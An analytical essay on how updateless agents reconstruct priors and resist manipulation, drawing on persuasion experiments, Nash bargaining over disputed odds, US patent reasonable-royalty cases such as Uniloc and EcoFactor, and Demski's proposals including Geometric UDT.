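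Her calculation of fit depends on a false assumption about herself. She actually swerves when dared, so both types of predictor dare. The dare therefore fits every prior equally well and gives her no reason to raise her estimate of crazy predictors. If she had noticed this, she would have kept her old estimate and, if it was below 1/10, gone on daring.

Whether a counterparty gains depends on what it wants the agent to do. As the prior moves towards the actual outcome, the agent becomes more likely to act as an updateful agent would. This helps an opponent who wants Alice to respond to a dare, but hurts a claimant who wants payment for a coin that has already landed.

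### Advisers who explain the past

Experiments suggest that people find a well-fitted explanation persuasive even when they know that its author has no special knowledge. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, paired investors with advisers for ten rounds. In each round, both saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success could have changed only then. The investor estimated the current chance of success and earned more for accuracy. The adviser could send the investor a date for the change and the chances of success before and after it.

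Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate. Investors knew that the three types were equally common but not which type they had. In one treatment, the advisers knew the truth. In another, they knew no more than the investors, and the investors were told so. A fully strategic investor would have had no reason to listen to these uninformed advisers.

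Investors still gave higher estimates when their adviser wanted a high one, and their estimates were less accurate when the adviser's interests differed from theirs. Advisers also revised their account of the past to support their claims about the present. Barron and Fries describe a company whose success rate was 66% until its chief executive left after year 6, and 50% from then on. An adviser who wants a high estimate could move the change to year 3 and claim rates of 33% before it and 72% after it. Only the 72% matters to the investor, but the changed date and the 33% make it fit the record.

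Another treatment tested whether fit causes people to believe an explanation. Investors received one message from a human adviser and one from a computer, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they thought was closer to the truth. The computer always gave the true current chance of success. In some rounds it added the best-fitting account of the past, and in others a random one. Investors were less likely to choose the computer's message when its account fitted badly, even though the chance it gave was correct.

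In the first round, the computer sent the whole truth, and investors chose the human adviser's version 49% of the time, so having the truth in front of them did little to help them recognise it. Some of the advisers were paid to be accurate, so this doesn't mean that advisers misled half of the investors. Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, including revealing what the adviser stood to gain, but none of them brought the average investor closer to the truth.

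When the competing message from the computer fitted the record better, human advisers sent messages that also fitted better and exaggerated less, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model predicts. But investors didn't always choose the better-fitting of two messages, so the model's rule that they do is only an approximation.

Only some people choose between explanations by how well they fit the data. In an experiment that Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) registered as *Which interpretation to follow?*, people chose between two or three advisers who gave different causal explanations of the same data. An early paper on this work, *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, sorted people into three main types. Some followed the explanation under which they stood to gain the most, some chose cautiously, and some checked how well each explanation fitted the data. Ambuehl and Thysen later ran a redesigned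 experiment, in which most of the people who couldn't identify the correct explanation chose cautiously, based on the worst that could happen. Tripling the stakes didn't change the results.

A cautious chooser of this kind is hard to sway with an explanation made to fit what happened, but its choices are easy to predict. In the mugging, the worst result of paying is −$100 and the worst result of refusing is $0, so it refuses whatever anybody says about the coin. In Chicken, the worst result of daring is a crash, so it swerves without the predictor having to offer any explanation.

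People may also find it hard to put a story out of their minds. The website Evidence Investor describes a study in which participants heard information about a company and then learned that it was irrelevant. Information presented as a false story still moved their beliefs by 4.22 percentage points, compared with about one point for information without a story. The effect is small on a 100-point scale, but an agent reconstructing a prior has to completely set aside what it has heard.

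### Language models as persuaders

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tests how well AI language models persuade, but it doesn't measure persuasion through explanations made to fit what happened. It is based on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which the speaker chooses what information to release and the listener interprets it correctly. Such a listener can be misled on a particular occasion, but its beliefs, averaged over everything the speaker might have released, equal its prior. A listener who accepts whichever explanation fits best has no such protection, because the persuader can choose the explanation after seeing the facts and push the listener the same way every time.

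Cheng and You had one model try to move another towards a position on a controversial claim, and scored how far the listener's stated position moved. The persuaders included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the listener was always a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger models moved the listener further. After training by trial and error on the same task, a model with only 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger ones. Ratings by 45 people, who reviewed 149 of the conversations, suggested that the listener's position usually moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount.

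These results show that language models can learn to persuade another model, but not how often a model would accept a false explanation of facts it already has, or whether it would let such an explanation change its prior.

### Listeners who demand that rivals be ruled out

An agent can also resist by refusing to accept an explanation just because it fits. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) compare a naive listener, who accepts any causal story consistent with the data, with a wary one, who accepts a story only if the data rule out every rival. Both know the full statistical relationships between the variables they have heard of, so neither can mistake a chance pattern for a real one. A persuader can convince the naive listener that one thing causes another whenever the two are correlated. The wary listener needs more evidence, and nobody can convince them that causation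 runs in the wrong direction.

But a persuader can mislead a wary listener by choosing which variables to mention. In one example, people with business degrees earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead to both the degree and the higher pay. A business school tells an employee about job experience, which is unrelated to having a degree in the population as a whole but is related to it among people who earn the same amount. If degree, experience and pay were the only variables, this pattern could arise only if the degree and experience both affected pay, so the employee concludes that the degree raises pay. Everything the school said about the data was true, and the employee correctly ruled out every other explanation she could construct.

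Her employer will find it harder to correct her. Even if he tells her about ability, she can see that degrees and pay are still correlated among equally able people, because social skills affect both. To persuade her that the degree has no effect on pay, he has to mention every common cause of the two, and there could be many. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that a persuader can often establish a causal link by revealing one or two well-chosen variables, but can disprove a link only by revealing all the common causes.

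A wary agent would reject "it was always going to be tails", because a fair coin can also land tails. But a single toss can't show that the coin was fair either, so the agent's 50–50 prior has to come from something else, such as Omega's word that the coin was fair.

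## How do claims about the ex ante position change a bargain?

People who disagree about a prior may have to bargain over it when nobody can vouch for the odds as Omega does. Suppose companies A and B both applied for a broadcasting licence worth $100 million, and the regulator gave it to B. If they share equipment, the licence will be worth $120 million. Both companies are updateless, so they want to divide the $120 million as they would have agreed before the award. They never discussed a deal then, so they now have to reconstruct q, the probability that A would win.

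As in Demski's bargain between heads and tails, the result depends on what each side would get without an agreement, which economists call the disagreement point. Before the award and without a deal, A could have expected 100q and B 100(1 − q), in millions of dollars. If A gets x and B gets the rest, the product of their gains over those amounts, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises, is

(x − 100q) × (20 + 100q − x)

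The two factors add up to 20, so the product is largest when each is 10. Each company gets what it could have expected anyway plus half of the extra 20, so A gets 100q + 10. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's axioms justify this even split of the surplus.

| Agreed q | A's expectation without a deal | B's expectation without a deal | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
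| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| 0 (judged after the award) | 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |

If A can persuade B to raise its estimate of the probability q from 0.5 to 0.7, A gains 20, which is as much as cooperation adds in total. Arguing about q is unusually valuable here because q affects both sides' fallbacks. If a and b are A's and B's expectations without a deal, A's share is 60 + (a − b)/2, so A gains only 50 cents for each dollar it adds to its own fallback. Raising q also lowers B's fallback by the same amount, which gains A another 50 cents.

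B would prefer to set time 0 after the award, when A's chance was already 0. At even odds, that saves B 50. Changing the bargaining rule matters less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to each side's maximum possible gain. Since each company could have gained at most 20, it gives the same answer as the Nash solution.

A's claims about the ex ante position must leave room for a deal. Suppose A insists that it would have put its own chance at 0.8, while B would have put A's chance at 0.5. A would then have held out for at least 80 and B for at least 50, but they had only 120 to divide. They would never have made a deal, so there is no deal for B to honour. A can avoid this problem by claiming that B would also have put A's chance at 0.8.

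### Lying about tastes and lying about odds

Economists have studied what happens when people misstate a different input to a bargain, their utility functions. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first values every dollar equally. The second is averse to risk, and her utility is the square root of what she receives. If she gets x, the Nash solution maximises √x × (100 − x), which gives her $33.33. She gets less than half because she is keener to avoid ending up with nothing. If she pretends to value every dollar equally, she gets $50.

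Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this kind of lie. When two parties divide a single good by Nash's rule, each does best to claim the least aversion to risk that the rules allow, whatever the other claims. If nobody can claim to enjoy risk, both claim to be indifferent to it and they split the good equally, regardless of their true attitudes.

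*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extended the analysis to several goods and to a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither party could gain by changing its lie if the other kept to its own. The equilibrium outcomes include, roughly, the divisions the parties would reach if they started with equal incomes and traded at market prices according to their true tastes, so the division can still be fairly good when both parties lie.

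Some of this also applies to priors. Suppose an arbitrator asks A and B to estimate q and uses the average. A reports 1 and B reports 0, so the arbitrator uses 0.5 and A gets 60 whatever its true chance was. If that chance was 0.2, honest reports would have given A only 30.

The equal split is less secure when the two sides can lie about priors rather than their attitudes to risk. Crawford and Varian's liars face the same limit, because neither can claim to enjoy risk, but the limits on a claim about q depend on what the arbitrator will believe. If the arbitrator will believe a q as high as 0.9 from A and as low as 0.4 from B, the average is 0.65 and A gets 75. Each side then has a reason to spend money on making more extreme claims in its own favor believable.

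Two different reports about tastes can also both be true, so a bargaining rule can accept both A's and B's attitudes to risk. If the companies name different values for q, somebody has to choose between them or combine them. But outsiders can check a claim about q against the regulator's past awards, which is much easier than checking how much somebody dislikes risk.

The models of distorted utilities also assume that people know the truth and choose what to report. The experiments with the motorcycle case suggest that people who know which side they are on often believe their own skewed estimates, so penalties for lying wouldn't remove the problem.

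### Reconstructing a patent licence

Under US federal law, a company that infringes a valid patent owes the patent holder at least a "reasonable royalty", a fee for using the invention. Sidak (2016) explains in *How Relevant Is Justice Cardozo’s “Book of Wisdom” to Patent Damages?* that courts often work out this royalty by asking what the two parties would have agreed to if they had negotiated a licence immediately before the infringement began. Lawyers call this the hypothetical negotiation.

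The courts are trying to compensate patent holders through rules that judges and juries can apply, so their practice can't establish which prior a rational agent should adopt. But it provides a long record of what well-paid experts do when money depends on a reconstruction, and of what judges have done to stop them.

Most experts organise their reconstruction around a list of fifteen factors from *Georgia-Pacific v. U.S. Plywood*, which a federal court in New York decided in 1970. Factor 1 is what the patent holder has charged others for the same patent. Factor 2 is what people pay for comparable patents, and factor 12 is the share of profit customary in the business for such an invention. Other factors include whether the two companies compete, how profitable the product is and what advantages the invention has over older methods. The court asked both what a willing buyer of the licence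 would have paid and what a willing seller would have accepted.

The questions on the list have no set weights. In *Bargaining Power and Patent Damages*, Sidak calls this a well-recognised problem and notes that the case law offers no algorithm or decision tree for combining the answers. An expert who answers every question honestly can still favour a client by choosing which answers to weight most heavily.

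The royalty also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side would have earned without a licence. Suppose an infringing phone maker earns $10 on each phone that uses a patented part and could have earned $8 with the best alternative part. If the patent holder would have earned nothing without a deal, an even split of the $2 gain makes the royalty $1 a phone. But nobody built a phone with the alternative part, so experts for both sides can only estimate what it would have earned. If the phone maker's expert persuades the court that the figure is $9.50, the royalty falls to 25 cents. If the patent holder's expert persuades it that the figure is only $4, the royalty rises to $3.

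In the broadcasting example, B could answer an extreme claim by pointing out that there would have been no deal. An infringer can't avoid paying that way, because the court assumes the negotiation succeeded.

### How much may the negotiators know?

The date of the hypothetical negotiation is fairly settled, but courts disagree about what the negotiators may know. *Siebrasse and Cotter on Reasonable Royalties* (Cotter 2014) describes two approaches that people often treat as the only options. In the "pure ex ante" approach, the court reconstructs the bargain the parties might have reached before the infringement, using only what they knew then. In the "pure ex post" approach, it considers the bargain they might have reached later, for example on the date of judgment.

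By the later date, the infringer may have built a factory around the invention and be unable to switch cheaply. The patent holder could then charge for the cost of switching as well as for the invention, which economists call hold-up. The pure ex ante approach avoids this, but it requires the court to ignore all later evidence of what the invention was worth.

Courts can also combine an early bargain with later facts, on the authority of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sinclair Refining Co. v. Jenkins Petroleum Process Co.* (1933). The defendant had broken a contract to hand over a patent application, and the Court held that the defendant's use of the device after the breach could help show what the invention was worth at the time of the breach. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the opinion, called such later experience a "book of wisdom".

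*Sinclair* concerned a broken contract rather than infringement, and lawyers still argue about how far it applies to royalties. Bloomberg Law's *Reasonable Royalty Patent Damages* (2014) reports that one court described a spectrum from a "blank slate" to "perfect hindsight", with the right point on it depending on the case. Each side can therefore argue for the point that suits it.

Suppose that when the infringement began, an invention had a 10% chance of adding $100 million to the infringer's profits and a 90% chance of adding nothing. If neither side had an alternative, an even split of the expected $10 million would have been a single payment of $5 million. Once the product has succeeded, a court that splits the actual profits evenly awards $50 million. If the product had failed, the same court would have awarded nothing, but patent holders have little reason to sue over failures, so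 hindsight tends to raise the awards that courts make.

The $50 million could be correct if the two companies would have agreed to a running royalty, which rises with use of the invention, instead of a lump sum. If the royalty was half of whatever the invention added to profits, its expected value before the launch was 10% of $50 million, or $5 million, the same as the lump sum. Such a contract is a policy, because it specifies a payment for each outcome. The court can then use the later sales figures to determine which payment is due, without changing the odds that the negotiators started with. But the product's success doesn't show that they would have agreed to a lump sum of $50 million.

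So the court can use later facts and still judge the deal ex ante, as long as it has good reason to think the parties would have made the payment depend on those facts. After a success, the patent holder gains $45 million at the infringer's expense if the court decides that the parties would have chosen a running royalty instead of a lump sum, so the patent holder argues for the royalty and the infringer for the lump sum. After a failure, each would have reason to argue the opposite.

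### $565 million or $7 million

In the trial that led to the Federal Circuit patent appeal *Uniloc USA v. Microsoft* (2011), two experts imagined the same negotiation and came up with royalties about 80 times apart. The jury found that Product Activation, a feature of Microsoft's Office and Windows, infringed Uniloc's patent on a system for registering software. Uniloc's expert, Gemini, put the royalty at $564,946,803, while Microsoft's expert, Napper, proposed a lump sum of no more than $7 million. The jury awarded $388 million.

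Gemini started with an internal Microsoft document that valued a product key at between $10 and $10,000. He took the lowest figure and gave Uniloc $2.50 of it, using a rule of thumb that the patent owner gets 25% of the profits. After considering several of the Georgia-Pacific factors, he decided that they roughly balanced out and multiplied $2.50 by 225,978,721 licences. Although he used the lowest valuation, each dollar of that $10 added more than $56 million to the total.

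Some evidence supported the 25% rule. Robert Goldscheider, its leading proponent, based it on the licences of a Swiss company with 18 licensees, and a study he published in 2002 found a median rate of 22.6% across industries. Lower courts had routinely accepted the rule, often because neither side objected.

The Federal Circuit nevertheless rejected the rule as "fundamentally flawed" and barred testimony that relied on it. The judges pointed out that it would predict the same opening split for twelve patents on a pioneering hard drive as for one patent on a tiny improvement in photographic film. Gemini had recommended the rule only once outside litigation, in a matter involving a power tool, and had no evidence that Uniloc or Microsoft ever began negotiations that way.

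Uniloc's side had argued that the 25% was only a starting point, which other factors could then adjust. The court answered that legitimate adjustments don't fix a bad starting point. In Gemini's calculation the adjustments cancelled out, so the result was still 25%. By the same reasoning, an expert who borrowed the even split from Nash's solution would need to show that these two companies would have split their gains evenly.

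An agent that starts from equal weights for every hypothesis is open to the same criticism, but it can't deal with the problem as the court did. Patent holders bear the burden of proving their damages, so a court can reject a default figure and tell them to find better evidence. An agent reconstructing a prior may have no better evidence, and it still needs some starting weights.

The court also objected to how Gemini defended his result. As a "check", he compared his $565 million with Microsoft's estimated $19.28 billion in total revenue from the products, and showed the jury a pie chart in which the royalty was 2.9% of that revenue. He added that software royalties usually average above 10%. But patent holders may use a product's entire revenue only if the patented feature creates the demand for the product, and Uniloc conceded that customers didn't buy Office or Windows for Product Activation.

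Uniloc's lawyer then used the same revenue to ridicule the $7 million. He suggested to Napper that $7 million was "approximately .000035%" of $20 billion, and Napper agreed, but said that using total revenue was inappropriate. The correct figure is 0.035%, a thousand times larger. The trial judge told the jury not to base its award on total revenue, but later concluded that "the $19 billion cat was never put back into the bag" and ordered a new trial on damages. The Federal Circuit upheld that order.

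### Choosing and writing the precedents

Without a general rule of thumb, experts rely more on real licences, and they can choose which ones to call comparable. *Uniloc* cites an earlier case, *ResQNet v. Lansa* (2010), in which the patent holder's expert pushed the royalty rate above 10% with licences that had no connection to the invention. The court required a link between each licence and the technology in dispute, because it worried that patent holders could otherwise inflate royalties with "conveniently selected licenses".

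That requirement doesn't help much if a patent holder can write useful statements into its licences. In the Federal Circuit's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), EcoFactor had sued Google over a smart thermostat patent. Its expert, Kennedy, relied on three licences that EcoFactor had granted for lump sums to settle earlier disputes. In each preamble, EcoFactor stated that it had accepted the sum based on what it believed was a reasonable royalty per unit, a rate redacted as $X in the published opinion. Kennedy testified that the three licensees had agreed to pay $X per unit and that Google would have agreed to the same. The jury awarded $20,019,300, which matched neither side's proposal.

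The court heard the case en banc, with ten judges instead of the usual three, and in May 2025 it voted eight to two to order a new trial on damages. The majority found that only EcoFactor had endorsed $X. One licensee, Schneider, had insisted on wording making clear that it did not accept the rate as reasonable. Schneider's and Daikin's licences also stated that the lump sum was not based on sales and was not a royalty.

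Kennedy also relied on EcoFactor's chief executive, who testified that the company had multiplied $X by each licensee's past and expected sales. But neither he nor anyone else at EcoFactor had seen the sales figures. Without them, a lump sum is consistent with almost any rate. A payment of $1 million could be $1 on each of a million thermostats or $5 on each of 200,000.

In a settlement, the patent holder has more reason than the licensee to care about such a preamble. A licensee that pays a lump sum never has to pay the stated rate, so it may let the statement stand in exchange for ending the dispute. The patent holder can then use the statement against the next company it sues. Written records from before a dispute usually deserve more trust than memories from after it, but the difference is smaller if one side wrote the records with later disputes in mind.

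Under the court's ruling, EcoFactor's statements in the licence preambles could still show what EcoFactor would have accepted, but not what anybody else would have. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Some Thoughts on EcoFactor* (2025) also notes that they could be used as evidence of EcoFactor's own position. Its author, Cotter, had joined a group of law professors in asking the court to reverse. Even this limited use seems generous, because a company that knows courts will read its preambles has a reason to overstate what it would accept.

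Judge Reyna's dissent in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (FindLaw) argued that the majority should have asked whether Kennedy had enough evidence to call $X reasonable, since nobody claimed that the licences bound the three companies to that rate. Reyna pointed to undisputed evidence of the companies' market shares, which jurors could have used to estimate the companies' sales and check whether the lump sums fitted the rate. If that evidence was as good as Reyna thought, the majority kept jurors from hearing an opinion that they could have tested.

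The majority accepted that the same facts can support a range of reasonable royalties and that there may be more than one reliable way to estimate them. It objected to Kennedy's testimony because he stated as fact that three companies had agreed to $X, when the evidence he relied on pointed the other way. An expert who gets the facts right can still choose the method that produces the highest defensible royalty.

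### When nobody can establish the odds

It makes sense for a court to exclude evidence that it fears will mislead a jury, even if some of that evidence is informative. An agent reasoning on its own can instead give a self-interested statement a little weight, provided it can judge how much. But it lacks an opposing expert to point out what it has overlooked and a judge with no stake in the result.

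Courts also have to set a royalty when the evidence doesn't settle the amount. In an opinion discussed by Comparative Patent Remedies (2017), Judge Learned Hand called the reasonable royalty "a device in aid of justice" for approximating something incalculable. He thought this was better than awarding nothing to a patent holder who had certainly been wronged.

A and B have no such reason to settle for a rough figure. B did nothing wrong by winning the licence, and if the two companies never agree on q, B keeps the $100 million. At even odds, the deal would leave it with only $60 million, so B gains $40 million if it can persuade A that nobody will ever know what the odds were.

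## Can a reconstruction rule be made hard to manipulate?

Companies A and B would have had less to argue about if they had agreed, before the regulator awarded the licence, on how they would later estimate A's chances. An agent can try to do the same on its own by choosing how to reconstruct its priors before it knows which answer will suit it.

### Fixing the rule early

A rule adopted early would specify where time 0 goes, which knowledge to set aside and how to weight the hypotheses. An agent that keeps to it can't move time 0 to just after the bad news, or switch from a simplicity prior to equal weights because equal weights favour Nomega. *Open-minded updatelessness* favours something similar, a set of principles that gives the agent a prior over whatever possibilities it can conceive of. When Alice first thinks of crazy predictors, her principles would already determine how much weight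 those predictors get.

Some principles are harder to influence than others. If Alice gives equal weight to every type of driver on her list, a predictor knows that one dare will take her from 0 to 1/2. Macé and colleagues suggest she might instead consider which evolutionary processes could have shaped her opponents and what mix of strategies those processes would produce. Splitting a type in two wouldn't change that mix.

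The drawback is that the agent may bind itself to poor principles. Macé and colleagues concede that a young agent's priors may be arbitrary, or rest on principles it would reject on reflection, so they want agents to be able to revise the principles too. They add that good principles for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims may not exist. But an agent that is allowed to revise its principles can find fault with them because following them would cost it $100.

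An agent could compromise by applying new principles only to cases whose facts it hasn't yet seen, much as legislatures usually apply new criminal laws only to future conduct. If Alice realises mid-game that equal weights were a mistake, she still swerves in that game and uses better weights in the next. She loses little by waiting if she plays often, but the compromise is useless if only the first game matters. It also doesn't protect someone who has no rule yet and first hears of Omega after the coin has landed.

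### One prior for everybody

An agent couldn't choose a prior to suit itself if there were only one correct prior and everyone knew it. Meacham uses such a prior in global cohesive decision theory, which extends the idea of a policy from one agent to all of them. A global strategy G assigns a full policy to every possible agent, and its score is

GCoEU(G) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : G) · u(wⱼ)

Here the oupᵢ are the candidates for the objective ur-prior, and cr(oupᵢ) is the agent's present confidence in each. Each agent then does its part in the highest-scoring global strategy. Meacham meant this to coordinate different agents the way the original theory coordinates one agent's acts at different times.

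If A and B both knew the objective prior, and it determined A's chance of winning, they would not disagree about q. They would still disagree about the money, because each company scores global strategies by its own u. If each cares only about its own profits, A's favourite strategy is one in which B hands over the whole $120 million, and B's favourite is the reverse.

It is also doubtful that anyone can identify such a prior. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) says that subjective Bayesians require priors only to be coherent. It says objective Bayesians also want them to be as flat as possible, but still need an account of flatness. Without one, a flat prior can support either answer to Omega. A prior that is flat over heads and tails gives heads a probability of 1/2. But suppose the agent lists heads once and tails 101 times, once for each floor tile the coin might land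 on. A prior that is flat over this list gives heads a probability of 1/102, which is just low enough to justify refusing.

The same paper defends adding norms that apply directly to posteriors, the credences an agent has after seeing the evidence. An early example is the philosopher Abner Shimony's norm of open-mindedness, which requires, roughly, that every hypothesis the agent takes seriously could end up with a high posterior. The norm rules out a prior that gives heads no chance, the crudest excuse for keeping the $100. But it allows a prior that gives heads a 0.5% chance, which also supports refusing to pay.

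### Discounting interested parties

Alice could give less weight to any possibility she first hears of from somebody who gains if she takes it seriously. If she gives it no weight, she always dares, as she would under the unexploitable version of open-mindedness, and so she crashes into every driver who really is crazy.

She could also halve the probability she would otherwise have given. Suppose that 5% of predictors are crazy and an opponent has talked her into believing 15%. She settles on 7.5%, dares, and averages −0.5, compared with −1 for swerving. If instead 15% are crazy and her estimate was right, she again settles on 7.5% and dares, but averages −1.5. She gains 0.5 in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second, so halving helps only if exaggerated warnings are more common than accurate ones. An opponent who knows that she halves can also exaggerate more. If he talks her into 25%,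 she settles on 12.5% and swerves.

It would be better to discount only the speaker's word, and then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. A homeowner who first hears about floods from an insurer can look up how often her street has flooded, and the records are the same whoever told her to look. But flood records won't show her a different risk that the insurer left out, and Alice may have no record of past drivers to consult.

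The rule should also apply to the agent's own ideas. An agent that wants to keep its $100 has an interest in thinking of Nomega, so it should treat Nomega with the same suspicion as a possibility raised by an opponent. Patent courts limit how far a company can rely on its self-serving statements, but an agent has to apply that limit to itself.

### Leaving room for the unforeseen

A reserve for surprises, like the 5% that kept Alice daring, limits what an opponent can achieve, but nobody has a convincing way to choose its size. An agent might avoid this problem by including every possibility from the start, so that it needs no reserve.

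*Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) examines regularity, the principle that no coherent hypothesis should get a probability of 0. David Lewis defended it on the grounds that conditionalization can never raise a probability of 0. If Alice's prior obeyed regularity, it would already give some probability to crazy predictors, onlookers and everything else an opponent might mention, so an opponent couldn't change it by mentioning them.

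Greco objects that only a logically omniscient agent could have such a prior. Thirty independent yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers. The computer scientist George Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem. Greco also retells a fable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. Its designers have taught it to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

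In Greco's alternative, an agent builds a small model of its situation before assigning probabilities within it. Whether the agent is open-minded depends on how it builds the model, which is hard to formalise. If Greco is right, a reserve can't stop selective disclosure, because an opponent who mentions crazy predictors but not the onlooker influences what goes into Alice's model before she assigns any probabilities.

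*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that suspects its own models are incomplete. The agent can't move some probability to the missing models, because it doesn't know what they are. So the paper gives it a separate quantity, the value it places on learning something unforeseeable.

In Chicken, a quantity like this could slow down a commitment race. Under Alice's original prior, committing to dare is worth 0 and staying updateful is worth −1, so she would stay uncommitted only if she assigned a value above 1 to what she might discover by waiting. But that value is as subjective as the size of a reserve, and an opponent who wants her to stay uncommitted has a reason to tell her that much is left to discover.

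### Waiting for the priors to agree

An agent that can't decide between several reasonable priors could act only when the same action is best under all of them. In counterfactual mugging, suppose it accepts every prior that gives heads a probability between 40% and 60%. The expected value of paying then ranges from $3,940 to $5,960, so paying is better than refusing under every prior, and the agent pays.

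If the set of priors is wide, they may never agree on whether to pay. If they put the chance of heads anywhere between 0.5% and 50%, paying is worth between −$49.50 and $4,950, while refusing is always worth 0. The usual ways of choosing then give opposite answers. If the agent picks the act with the better worst case, it refuses. If it picks the act that could fall least short of the alternative, it pays, because paying can fall short by at most $49.50 and refusing by as much as $4,950. An agent that wants to keep its money can choose the worst-case rule, and then it needs only one prior that puts the chance of heads below 1/101 to count as reasonable.

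An agent gets more protection if it keeps to an existing plan until every prior favours a change. Alice would keep daring unless all her reasonable priors put crazy predictors above 10%, so an opponent would have to raise the lowest estimate instead of the average. But she would be slow to react to real danger. If 30% of predictors are crazy and one prior stays at 5%, she keeps daring and gets −3 on average when she could have −1. An agent that has just met Omega has no existing plan, so it could treat either keeping its money or honouring fair bets as the default.

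Learning causes a further problem for sets of priors. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) compares an agent that updates each prior in its old set with one that builds a new set from scratch by the same statistical procedure. In an example with two possible states, both agents choose cautiously after the same signal but make opposite choices.

Suppose an agent takes its best estimate of a hypothesis and allows 20 percentage points either way. It starts at 50%, so its range is 30% to 70%. It then sees a signal that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If it updates both ends of the range, it gets about 79% to 95%. If it updates only its best estimate, to 90%, and allows 20 points again, it gets 70% to 100%. If it accepts a bet only when the low end of its range is at least 75%, it will accept by the first method and decline by the second. Unless it has fixed the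 method in advance, it can use whichever one gives the answer it prefers.

### Demski's proposals

Demski's proposals let the agent keep learning without making it fully updateful. Under Eventual Learning, the agent at time t chooses the policy that is best by P_f(t), its beliefs after updating on everything it observed up to time f(t). That time may lag behind t but must keep increasing without limit. If f(t) equalled t, the agent would be updateful. Demski intends f(t) to grow more slowly than t, so that the agent can still learn to pay when Omega tosses a new coin each time.

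How long a ruled-out hypothesis keeps influencing an agent's decisions depends heavily on how fast f grows. Suppose the agent's evidence has ruled out Lizard World by day 100. If f(t) is half of t, Lizard World stops influencing its decisions on day 200. If f(t) is the square root of t, the influence lasts until day 10,000, more than 27 years later. With a slow f, the agent keeps paying Omega for longer, but it also keeps paying a fraud for longer. A late convert that wants to keep its $100 can pick a fast f, just as it could pick a late time 0. Eventual Learning doesn't help Alice either, because a dare works by making her revise her prior immediately.

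In 2024, Demski answered an imagined critic of Eventual Learning by saying that nobody had proved an updateless agent would choose to stay as it was. Since then, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has sketched basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. These results strengthen the critic's case, but they hold only under certain conditions. One of Demski's readers doubted that a person's decision to program a machine to do something would be correlated with the same things as the machine's own decision to do it a thousand years later. Demski thought a proof might have to assume that it would be, which the reader considered a big assumption.

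Another proposal keeps the agent updateless but limits how much any one branch, or possible course of events, can depend on what the agent does in the others. Demski asks whether an agent could eventually ignore branches with too many such connections, on the grounds that a fair prior shouldn't let them outweigh everything else. Suppose the agent counts at most $10,000 of any reward for what it would have done in another branch. A Nomega that offers $1 million then has no more influence than one that offers $10,000, but the agent also counts an honest Omega's offer of $1 million as only $10,000. The imagined critic objects that the world has no such limit, so the agent would be deluding itself. Demski concedes for now that reality doesn't rule out unlimited connections, but compares the limit to the common assumption in learning theory that exploring won't kill the learner. Without such an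 assumption, it is hard to prove that an agent learns anything.

### A prior that the agent is still learning

Demski also suggests treating the correct prior as something the agent has yet to learn. For example, designers might want an AI system to act on humanity's own prior. The system would make sacrifices for worlds that people don't believe in if its prior were broader than theirs, and it would turn down bets that people would gladly have made in advance if its prior already contained too much knowledge. So it has to estimate humanity's prior by studying people, and revise the estimate as it learns more.

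One reader saw no need for anything new here. If one envelope is worth $100, another loses $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which, an ordinary updateless agent will do the calculation and open the right envelope, or leave both alone if it runs out of time. Demski replied that a broad prior also contains hypotheses under which it matters what the agent does even in worlds where those hypotheses are false, as with the people who want puppies even in the rainbow world. An updateless agent may keep serving such a hypothesis after learning that it is false.

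*Geometric UDT* turns this into a definite procedure. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, it does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback, as in Nash's bargaining solution. No hypothesis ends up worse off than under the fallback. The machine that would have made rainbows whatever it observed now makes puppies if it learns that people value puppies. Any other arrangement that benefited the rainbow hypothesis would make the puppy hypothesis worse off.

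In counterfactual mugging, the procedure's recommendation depends on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying costs $100 under tails, so tails vetoes it and the agent refuses. If both belong to a single hypothesis, that Omega tossed a fair coin, the expected gain from paying is $4,950 and the agent pays. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which makes the division matter less, but tails could still veto paying.

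Nomega would have a veto too. The updateful fallback is to refuse to pay Omega, and Nomega pays $10,000 for refusing, so paying Omega would leave the agent worse off under the Nomega hypothesis. Listing Nomega as a separate hypothesis is therefore enough to justify refusing, however improbable Nomega is. Demski acknowledges a related flaw. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, no option is better than the fallback under both, so the product of the gains is never above zero and the procedure can't tell an improvement from the fallback. Demski tentatively suggests requiring agreement only from a winning coalition of hypotheses, but somebody would then have to decide which hypotheses may be left out.

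### Which updates are safe?

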